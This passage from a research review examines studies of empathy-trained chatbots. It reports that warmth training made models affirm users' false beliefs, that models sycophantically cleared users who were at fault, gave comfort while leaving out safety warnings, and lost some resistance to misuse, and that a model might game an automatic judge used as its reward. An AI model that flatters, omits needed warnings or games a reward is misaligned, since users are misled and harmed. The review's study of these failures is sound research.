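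Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, following PERM, the method that scores empathy from three points of view. The model's CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its TriviaQA score fell from 35% to 29% and its belief honesty score from 26% to 20%, while its medical exam score rose by 2 points and its maths score didn't change.

The reward included a language model's judgment of each reply's accuracy, but nothing checked the replies against known answers. The result looks like a small trade-off between empathy and truth, but it comes from a single run with no neutral control, and the 6-point difference in belief honesty is only seven or eight of MASK's 125 questions.

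### Why did cold training do so little harm?

Ibrahim and colleagues found that cold models kept most of their accuracy after training on ShareGPT conversations. The neutral control trained on conversations from the same collection and lost about 6 points. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

| | Cold control | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | Rewritten to be direct and concise | As ChatGPT wrote them |
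| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 for the two open models | 0.00002 |
| Models | Qwen-32b, Llama-70b, GPT-4o | Three models of about 8 billion parameters |
| Accuracy tests | Free-text answers | Mostly multiple choice |

The neutral models were trained on nearly five times as many conversations in total, at twice the learning rate, so their weights probably changed more. They were also much smaller. In the earlier study, the smallest model, Llama-8b, was the only one whose score fell on a broad test of knowledge, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that small models may be more easily damaged. They didn't include Llama-8b in the cold control.

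Llama-8b is the only model that appears in both studies. Its error rate on plain questions rose by 0.2 points after the lighter warmth training, while its scores on the three accuracy tests fell by an average of 6 points after the heavier training. The studies used different scoring, but a larger loss after heavier training is what one would expect if the amount of training mattered.

The replies themselves may be just as important. ShareGPT dates from 2023, so training on the neutral control taught newer models to imitate an older ChatGPT, including its mistakes and habits. GPT-4o had rewritten the cold replies to be direct and concise, which may have suited short factual questions. DeepSeek's 27-point loss on maths fits this explanation, because the model is built to reason at length before answering and the original replies contain no such reasoning. Nobody has tested the explanation by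 training on neutral replies rewritten by a newer model.

Multiple-choice tests also don't detect evasive answers, so Shi and colleagues may have missed some of the harm warmth does. But this can't explain why their neutral models did so badly.

The researchers' prompt could also have hidden some of the effect of warmth. Llama's scores before fine-tuning match its scores under the minimal prompt on ten of the eleven tests. If the fine-tuned models also ran with that prompt, they had instructions to avoid emotional language while the researchers measured the effects of warmth.

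### How much blame does warmth deserve?

The loss after warmth fine-tuning can be split into the loss from training on the conversations at all and any further loss from the warm tone. In the heavier training of small models, training on the conversations lowered scores on the accuracy tests by about 6 points on average, and the warm tone made almost no further difference. In the cold control, training on the conversations seems to have caused little loss, so most of the warm models' loss probably came from the warm tone.

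The two studies therefore conflict less than the abstract suggests. The neutral control shows that a model can lose accuracy without becoming warmer, but it does not show that warmth is harmless. In the body of their paper, Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to "both corpus mismatch and tone choice". This describes their results better than the abstract does, and the drop in Llama's medical reasoning under a warm prompt supports it.

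The criticism of the earlier study is partly right, because a cold control can't isolate the effect of warmth. But two of the three cold models performed about as well as their originals, which is hard to explain if training on these conversations always harms performance.

The dispute hardly bears on the finding about mistaken users. Ibrahim and colleagues had users state a false answer to a factual question. Shi and colleagues used a sycophancy test with questions about philosophy, politics and research opinions, which measures how often a model picks the answer that matches the user's stated view. The three models did so at least 93% of the time before any fine-tuning, so warmth could not have raised that rate much.

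A better experiment would fine-tune small and large models on three versions of the same conversations: one warmer, one colder and one with its warmth unchanged. The same model would rewrite all three to keep the quality of the writing constant. The experiment would repeat each run several times and score free-text answers, including answers to users who are sad or mistaken.

### Does empathy training need users who want agreement?

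*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* used reinforcement learning for a cleaner test of one possible cause, varying the share of validation-seeking users in training. It then ran each model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts and counted how often the model told the poster they were not at fault.

For every 10 percentage points added to that share, the models cleared 3 to 4 percentage points more of the posters whom Reddit had judged to be in the wrong. Without such users, the Qwen model's rate stayed at its starting level, so the researchers attribute the increase to the mix of users, not the empathy reward.

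The trained models could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't. With the default mix of users, they also cleared more of the posters who weren't at fault, up from 61% before training to between 67% and 78%. So training had lowered their threshold for agreeing with anyone. The share of at-fault posters they cleared rose almost as much when the posters asked to be told if they were wrong (11 points) as when they made no request (13 points).

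This is encouraging for anyone who wants empathy without flattery, but the models that avoided flattery may not have become noticeably more empathetic. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the original model scored 50.3 and the trained ones scored between 48 and 58, and their scores showed no consistent relationship with the share of validation-seeking users.

Training on human preference data could have a similar but weaker effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the replies people prefer are only slightly more validating than the ones they reject, and that the difference is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This weakens the idea that raters simply reward flattery. But a model that is rewarded many times for agreeing with users who are right could still learn to agree whether or not the user is right.

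### Teaching a model to disagree warmly

If warmth and agreement go together mainly because the training data pairs them, a developer could add examples that separate them, such as the warm, correct reply about the tablets. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, perhaps using replies by skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They didn't test either idea.

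Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something close to the first. They studied resistance to misuse (whether a model declines harmful requests) rather than accuracy. Ordinary warmth fine-tuning weakened this resistance in some of their four small models. They then rewrote the training conversations so that the users were blunt and sceptical and the replies were warm and calming. Resistance and warmth scores both improved in all four models.

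Making the users disagreeable and altering the replies both seem to matter. With disagreeable users but unaltered replies, the models regained much of their resistance, but two of the four became less warm than they were before training. Cheung and Yang attribute the link between warmth and compliance to the training data rather than to empathy itself. They argue that ordinary conversations don't require a reply to be warm while also holding a limit, so a model learns warmth and compliance together.

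Their results support that view but don't prove it. The advantage over ordinary warmth training was not statistically significant for Qwen in the main experiment. The automatic check also counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as signs of refusal, though an apologetic model might write them without refusing. Ibrahim and colleagues found no loss of resistance in their warm models, but Cheung and Yang used a learning rate 20 times higher, so heavier training may again explain part of the difference.

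A model that learns to decline harmful requests kindly could still give inaccurate answers, such as wrongly telling a worried relative that a patient can stop taking their tablets. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points after the new training, and Cheung and Yang did not test whether the models corrected users' false beliefs.

Other attempts to fix the problem in training have had mixed results. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* penalised endorsement during reinforcement learning, and the effect changed direction between runs. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established a way to train sycophancy out of a model, and they cite two studies in which training on carefully filtered data still produced it.

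### What a prompt can do for current models

Prompts have worked better, at least on one benchmark. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models from 2026, including GPT-6-Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where a simulated user pressed for agreement over five messages. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test this. In a second set of scenarios, seven of the eight failed to acknowledge the user's feelings properly in at most 5.5% of cases.

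A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but often made the replies cold. Gemini's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while the rate at which it failed to acknowledge feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. In a smaller check, a version of the prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still raised these failures in two of four models.

Pulipaka and colleagues then used a prompt to instruct four models to hold their position under pressure while recognising what the user had disclosed and responding with proportionate warmth. Gemini's sycophancy rate fell to 24.9% and GPT-6-Astra's from 27.4% to 8.2%, and none of the four models became colder. The accuracy prompt still reduced sycophancy by 5 to 18 points more, so some of the trade-off remained.

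The researchers tuned this prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They advise against using the benchmark's automatic judge as a training reward, since a model could learn to exploit it.

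## Can a reply seem empathetic without understanding or honesty?

A chatbot can give correct medical information and still misread how the user feels. Suppose the worried user feels guilty because they talked their mother into seeing the doctor who prescribed the blood pressure tablets. The reply "It's hard to watch your mum feel this ill" is kind and plausible, but it does not address the guilt. The user may still feel understood, in which case a rating of perceived empathy would be high.

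### Checking a guess against the person's own account

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues developed a way to detect such misreadings. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links between Accurately Inferring Contents of Other People's*, describe the steps:

1. Researchers film someone in a conversation.
2. That person watches the film, which stops at certain points, and reports what they were thinking and feeling at each one.
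3. An observer watches the film with the same stops and guesses each thought or feeling.
4. Independent judges compare the guesses with the reports.

The observer can be a stranger or the other person in the conversation. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, judges compared each guess about a partner's thoughts with what the partner reported. They gave it 0 points if the content was different, 1 if it was similar and 2 if it was essentially the same, and the score was the percentage of possible points. For example, one match and four misses in five guesses would earn 2 points out of 10, or 20%. The men in the study averaged about 20%, so a fair test of a chatbot would compare it with people rather than expect a score near 100%.

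The other method described earlier, in which observers continuously rate how a speaker feels, can't show whether an observer has misunderstood the cause of the feeling. An observer could rate the user's mood correctly while believing the user was frightened for their mother, when the user was ashamed of themselves. Hodges and colleagues mention a study that used both methods and found no correlation between the scores.

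Observers in Ickes's method rely more on what people say than on their expressions or gestures, which suggests that text alone could support fairly accurate guesses. But friends can guess better than strangers because they recognise references to earlier events, and a chatbot has no such history in its first conversation with a user.

### Feeling understood without being understood

People often can't tell when someone has misread them, because most guesses about other people's minds go unspoken. Hodges and colleagues report that studies using Ickes's method have rarely asked the people in the films how well understood they felt.

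Some of the best evidence comes from *Investigating the role of two types of understanding in relationship well-being* (Pollmann and Finkenauer, 2009), a study of 199 newlywed couples, nearly all Dutch. Each partner rated statements such as "My partner understands me well". They also described themselves and their partner on the same scales, so the researchers could check how accurately each knew the other. Feeling understood was independent of accurate knowledge, and only feeling understood predicted how well the relationship was going.

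That knowledge concerned lasting traits and behaviour, whereas Ickes's method tests knowledge of thoughts at particular moments, so the result may not fully apply to a single conversation. The feeling can also have some basis in reality. Pollmann and Finkenauer cite earlier research in which people's impressions of how responsive their partners were depended partly on how responsive the partners really were. Still, *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction* (2024) notes that people's beliefs about how well partners know each other often fail to predict what the partners actually know.

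Vague wording makes the difference harder to notice. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (Riehm, 2026), a theoretical paper without new data, proposes counting only statements specific enough to be wrong. "You're blaming yourself for sending her to the doctor" would count because it could be false and the user can say so, whereas "You care about your mum" fits almost anyone who would write such a message.

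Riehm also asks whether a chatbot continues to apply a user's correction. ELIZA, a 1966 program, turned users' sentences into questions and could bring back an earlier sentence, but it formed no view of the user. A modern chatbot that brings up the mother's dizziness again may also only be retrieving text. It would be better evidence of understanding if the chatbot took the user's guilt into account several messages after the user explained it, without a reminder.

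### A test for an empathetic chatbot

Researchers could adapt Ickes's method to compare a chatbot before and after empathy training. They would randomly assign users to one version, then ask them to report privately what they had been thinking and feeling at several points in the conversation. The chatbot would separately guess the user's thoughts and feelings at each point, and judges who didn't know which version had made the guesses would score their accuracy. Users would also rate how well understood they felt. If training raised those ratings but not the accuracy of the guesses, the improvement would probably be in the chatbot's wording.

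The test would need a baseline because some guesses are easy. "Worried about a relative" might be marked correct for half the people who ask about a parent's medicine. Judges could therefore also compare each guess with the report of a different user in a similar situation. Only a better match with the user's own report would show that the model had understood that particular user.

If a model correctly guesses how a user feels, that doesn't prove its reply depended on the guess, since it might write the same sympathetic opening whatever it inferred. To test this, researchers could give the model two versions of a conversation that differ in a single clue, one suggesting guilt and the other exhaustion. If the replies depend on what the model inferred about the user, they should differ in a way that fits the clue.

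The evaluations of TIDE, PARTNER and Microsoft's adapters relied on ratings or automatic scores of replies, which can't show whether a model's interpretation of a user matched the user's private report. RLVER gave its simulated users hidden goals, so researchers could test the trained model's understanding of them by asking it to name each goal and checking the answer. RLVER's reward, an emotion score, measures only how the simulated user reacted.

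### Comfort in place of help

A model can also recognise a user's feeling correctly but neglect what they are trying to do. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) calls this goal displacement. Its example is someone who has lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A helpful reply might acknowledge the fear, then tell them to file for unemployment benefits and work out their monthly spending. A reply that displaces the goal tells them to take time to process the news and lean on friends.

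Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios that vary two features: emotional distress and a hard constraint, which is a fact that makes the obvious answer wrong, such as a missed eligibility deadline. They collected 4,134 replies from 18 models and scored them without knowing which model wrote each one.

Raters score displacement by ignoring every purely supportive sentence and judging how complete the rest of the reply is. A complete answer scores 0 or 1, a noticeably thin one scores 2, and almost nothing scores 3. A reply counts as displaced if its two raters' scores average at least 2. The warm, correct reply about the tablets is not displaced, because all the advice remains without its first sentence. A reply that said only "It's hard to watch your mum feel this ill, and you're doing your best for her" would score 3, because nothing would remain.

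In scenarios with distress but no constraint, the user wants only support, so the test runs the other way and counts unsolicited problem-solving as the failure. These are some of the results:

| Model | Displaced: constraint, no distress | Displaced: constraint and distress | Unwanted problem-solving: distress only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
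| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.5% | 53.8% | 34.3% |

Across both kinds of scenario with a constraint, displacement ranged from 0% for five models to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o's rate was 17.0%, and its successor GPT-5.4's was 0%. So a chatbot can be made pleasant without giving comforting replies that omit the substance, at least in its first reply. Unwanted problem-solving has been more persistent, although each model faced only 35 such scenarios and GPT-5.4's rate of 5.7% represents just two replies.

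GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini failed far more often when the user expressed no distress. Their main fault was encouraging plans that couldn't work, which is hard to describe as too much sympathy for an upset user. The results for the three small open models fit the paper's title better, since distress made all three more likely to neglect the practical problem.

Two outside raters scored a sample of 191 replies, and their average agreed well with the researchers' scores for displacement (weighted kappa 0.82). But the rates don't measure how often displacement happens in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios and checked that each could get a displaced reply from at least one leading model.

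A low displacement score doesn't mean the advice is right, either. The dangerous reply could score low because its advice, "Let her stop the tablets", remains after the supportive sentences are removed. A separate score for whether the reply recognises the constraint should catch the missing warning.

Ariel and Laban also measured displacement at successive stages of training OLMo-2, an open model with published checkpoints. In scenarios with both a constraint and distress, the rate was 52.3% both before fine-tuning and after training on example replies, then fell to 13.8% after direct preference optimisation. Preference training can therefore reduce empty comfort, perhaps because people prefer replies that are both kind and useful. However, language models scored the replies in this comparison, and they agreed only moderately with the outside raters about displacement in the main data (0.49).

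### Affirming the user without stating a falsehood

A reply can be full of practical help and still flatter the user. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, call it social sycophancy when a model excessively protects a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image people want others to accept. They measure four forms:

- validating the user's feelings or point of view
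- hedging instead of giving clear guidance
- accepting the user's account of the problem without questioning it
- taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is

A reply can validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's framing without making a false statement. One study compared 11 models' replies with people's answers to 3,027 requests for advice. The models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

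These gaps don't prove that the models did anything wrong. Someone who asks how to make friends after having a baby may benefit from hearing that their nerves are normal, and people answering strangers online may offer too little support. The test of moral conflicts doesn't depend on how supportive people usually are. The researchers took 1,591 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the author not to be at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of cases, with rates ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

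A model that clears both parties isn't judging the conflict consistently. But part of the 48% could be due to the retelling, which may present the wrongdoer's conduct more gently. A model that sees only one account could reasonably be misled by it, as could a person who hears one side of a quarrel.

Training for truthfulness didn't reliably remove social sycophancy. After a Llama 70B model was tuned to be more truthful, its validation rate on the advice questions fell from 56 percentage points above people's rate to 18. Its tendency to accept the user's framing barely changed (from 30 points to 28), and it still cleared both sides of blame in 62% of conflicts. A smaller model tuned for truthfulness remained about as validating as its original version.

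Social sycophancy and goal displacement can occur separately. For example, a model might praise a risky plan and still explain exactly how to carry it out. Ariel and Laban had two people score 80 replies to complex questions that put little social pressure on the model. They found 28 sycophantic replies and 6 displaced ones, including 3 that were both. With so few displaced replies, that overlap is weak evidence by itself. But when they added social pressure to otherwise matched questions, sycophancy rose by 49 to 66 percentage points and displacement by at most 2.5.

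### What affirmation does to the person

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how sycophantic replies affect users in three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants either imagined being in the wrong in a conflict or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The replies they received either endorsed or disapproved of their conduct. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

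| Experiment | Participants | Effect of endorsement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where participants had a history with the other person, but one conversation still made a measurable difference. In messages to the other person, 50% of participants who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

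The first experiment is the most informative for anyone designing an empathetic chatbot. It varied the tone of a reply separately from whether the reply endorsed the user. Endorsement affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either. A developer could therefore keep a kind tone while withholding approval. Making only the tone colder would probably not remove the harm.

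Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot. They sometimes described the chatbot as objective or fair. A model trained on such ratings could learn to endorse users while appearing more empathetic.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people doubt themselves, and the effect of endorsement alone can't be determined. The experiments also measured intentions and messages written for the study, not how many participants later apologised.

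### False statements and missing warnings

In the earlier experiments, warmth fine-tuning made models agree with false beliefs more often. This is the easiest kind of dishonesty to test, because researchers can compare the reply with the model's answers to neutral prompts, as MASK does.

When a reply misleads by omission, it contains no false statement to compare with what the model believes. Suppose a model, when asked neutrally, consistently answers that patients shouldn't stop blood pressure tablets without medical advice, but tells the worried user only that they are a loving child who is doing their best. The reassurance may be true, but the user could take the missing warning as permission to stop the tablets. To detect this, researchers would first establish what the model believes about stopping them and then check whether its reply includes the warning.

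The goal-displacement benchmark alone can't show whether a model that gives no warning detected the problem or missed it. Ariel and Laban argue that GPT-4o-mini's pattern looks more like a habit than a lack of ability, because the model handled most constraints well when the user was also distressed. This is suggestive, but the two sets of scenarios differed, and asking the model directly about each constraint would be better evidence.

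A reply can leave something out and still be honest. A bereaved person who wants to talk doesn't need a list of symptoms they might have noticed sooner. But the worried user is about to act, and the missing sentence could change what they do.

### Does "I feel for you" deceive?

Both kinds of dishonesty above concern the user's situation, whereas "I feel for you" is a claim about the chatbot, and there is no agreed way to check it. Critics of AI empathy, including the psychologist Anat Perry, whom Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, argue that AI cannot truly empathise because it has no emotions. If they are right, the sentence is false and deceives any user who believes it. It harms users if they then confide in or trust the chatbot more than they otherwise would.

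The effect of AI labels offers some support for the second step. As described earlier, telling people that a reply came from AI lowered their sense of connection with the writer much more than their sense that the reply was accurate. Many readers apparently take caring words as a sign that somebody cares, and revise that impression when they learn that the words came from AI.

Michael Inzlicht and colleagues are more favourable to AI's expressions of empathy because these can help people regardless of what produces them. In studies Inzlicht co-wrote, readers rated AI replies highly even when they knew the source, so the appeal doesn't depend entirely on mistaking a program for a person. Expressions of empathy are also partly conventional. A bank clerk who writes "I'm sorry for your loss" isn't reporting grief, and few customers would feel deceived to learn that the clerk felt none.

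A critic can answer that the clerk could have felt something, and that the customer knows roughly how much to read into a bank's letter. Conventions for chatbots are newer, and a lonely person who talks to one every night may not treat its words as a formality. Telling people that a reply comes from AI may not be enough either. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people trusted advice less when they thought it came from AI, yet it influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much. However, that experiment tested endorsement rather than claims of feeling.

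The argument from usefulness has a limit too. A comforting falsehood can be useful, so showing that a phrase helps doesn't show that it is honest. The argument from convention answers the charge more directly, but it covers some phrases better than others:

| Phrase | What it claims | How a researcher could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "That sounds frightening." | Something about the user's situation | Ask the user |
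| "I'm sorry to hear that." | Regret, though often only as a courtesy | Ask users how literally they take it |
| "I feel your pain." | A shared feeling | No agreed test |
| "My mum had the same trouble." | A personal history | False for any chatbot |

Language models already seem to treat claims of personal experience differently from expressions of feeling. In the template study, the first three models never claimed a personal experience. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest this may be a design choice, because users could find such claims strange or deceptive. Yet the same template includes "I'm so sorry to hear that", which the researchers classify as expressing the writer's own feelings.

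Comparing "I feel your pain" with the model's answers to neutral questions about whether it has feelings partially tests whether the phrase is honest. If the model consistently answers that it has none, the phrase contradicts the belief those answers indicate. If it answers that it doesn't know, the phrase claims too much. But training shapes both the phrase and the answers, so a developer could make them consistent without learning anything about whether the model feels. "That sounds frightening" avoids this problem, though it can still be wrong about how the user feels.

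### What OpenAI says it wants

OpenAI has publicly treated excessive support as a fault, including in its explanation of the withdrawn GPT-4o update. It later presented GPT-5 as designed to minimise sycophancy, a claim outsiders can check using *ELEPHANT*. GPT-5 told both sides of a conflict that they were not at fault in 22% of cases, down from 40% for GPT-4o. But it accepted questionable assumptions in about 95% of messages that contained them, up from 84% for GPT-4o and more than any other model tested.

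In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI lists "honesty and transparency" and "care" among five values for its models. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and users' instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what they want. Under that principle, a chatbot should listen to someone who asks only to be heard and answer someone who asks what to do first. The worried user has only announced a plan, without asking for either. The warm, correct reply can be both honest and caring, because it acknowledges how hard the situation is, warns against stopping the tablets, and doesn't claim that the chatbot feels anything.
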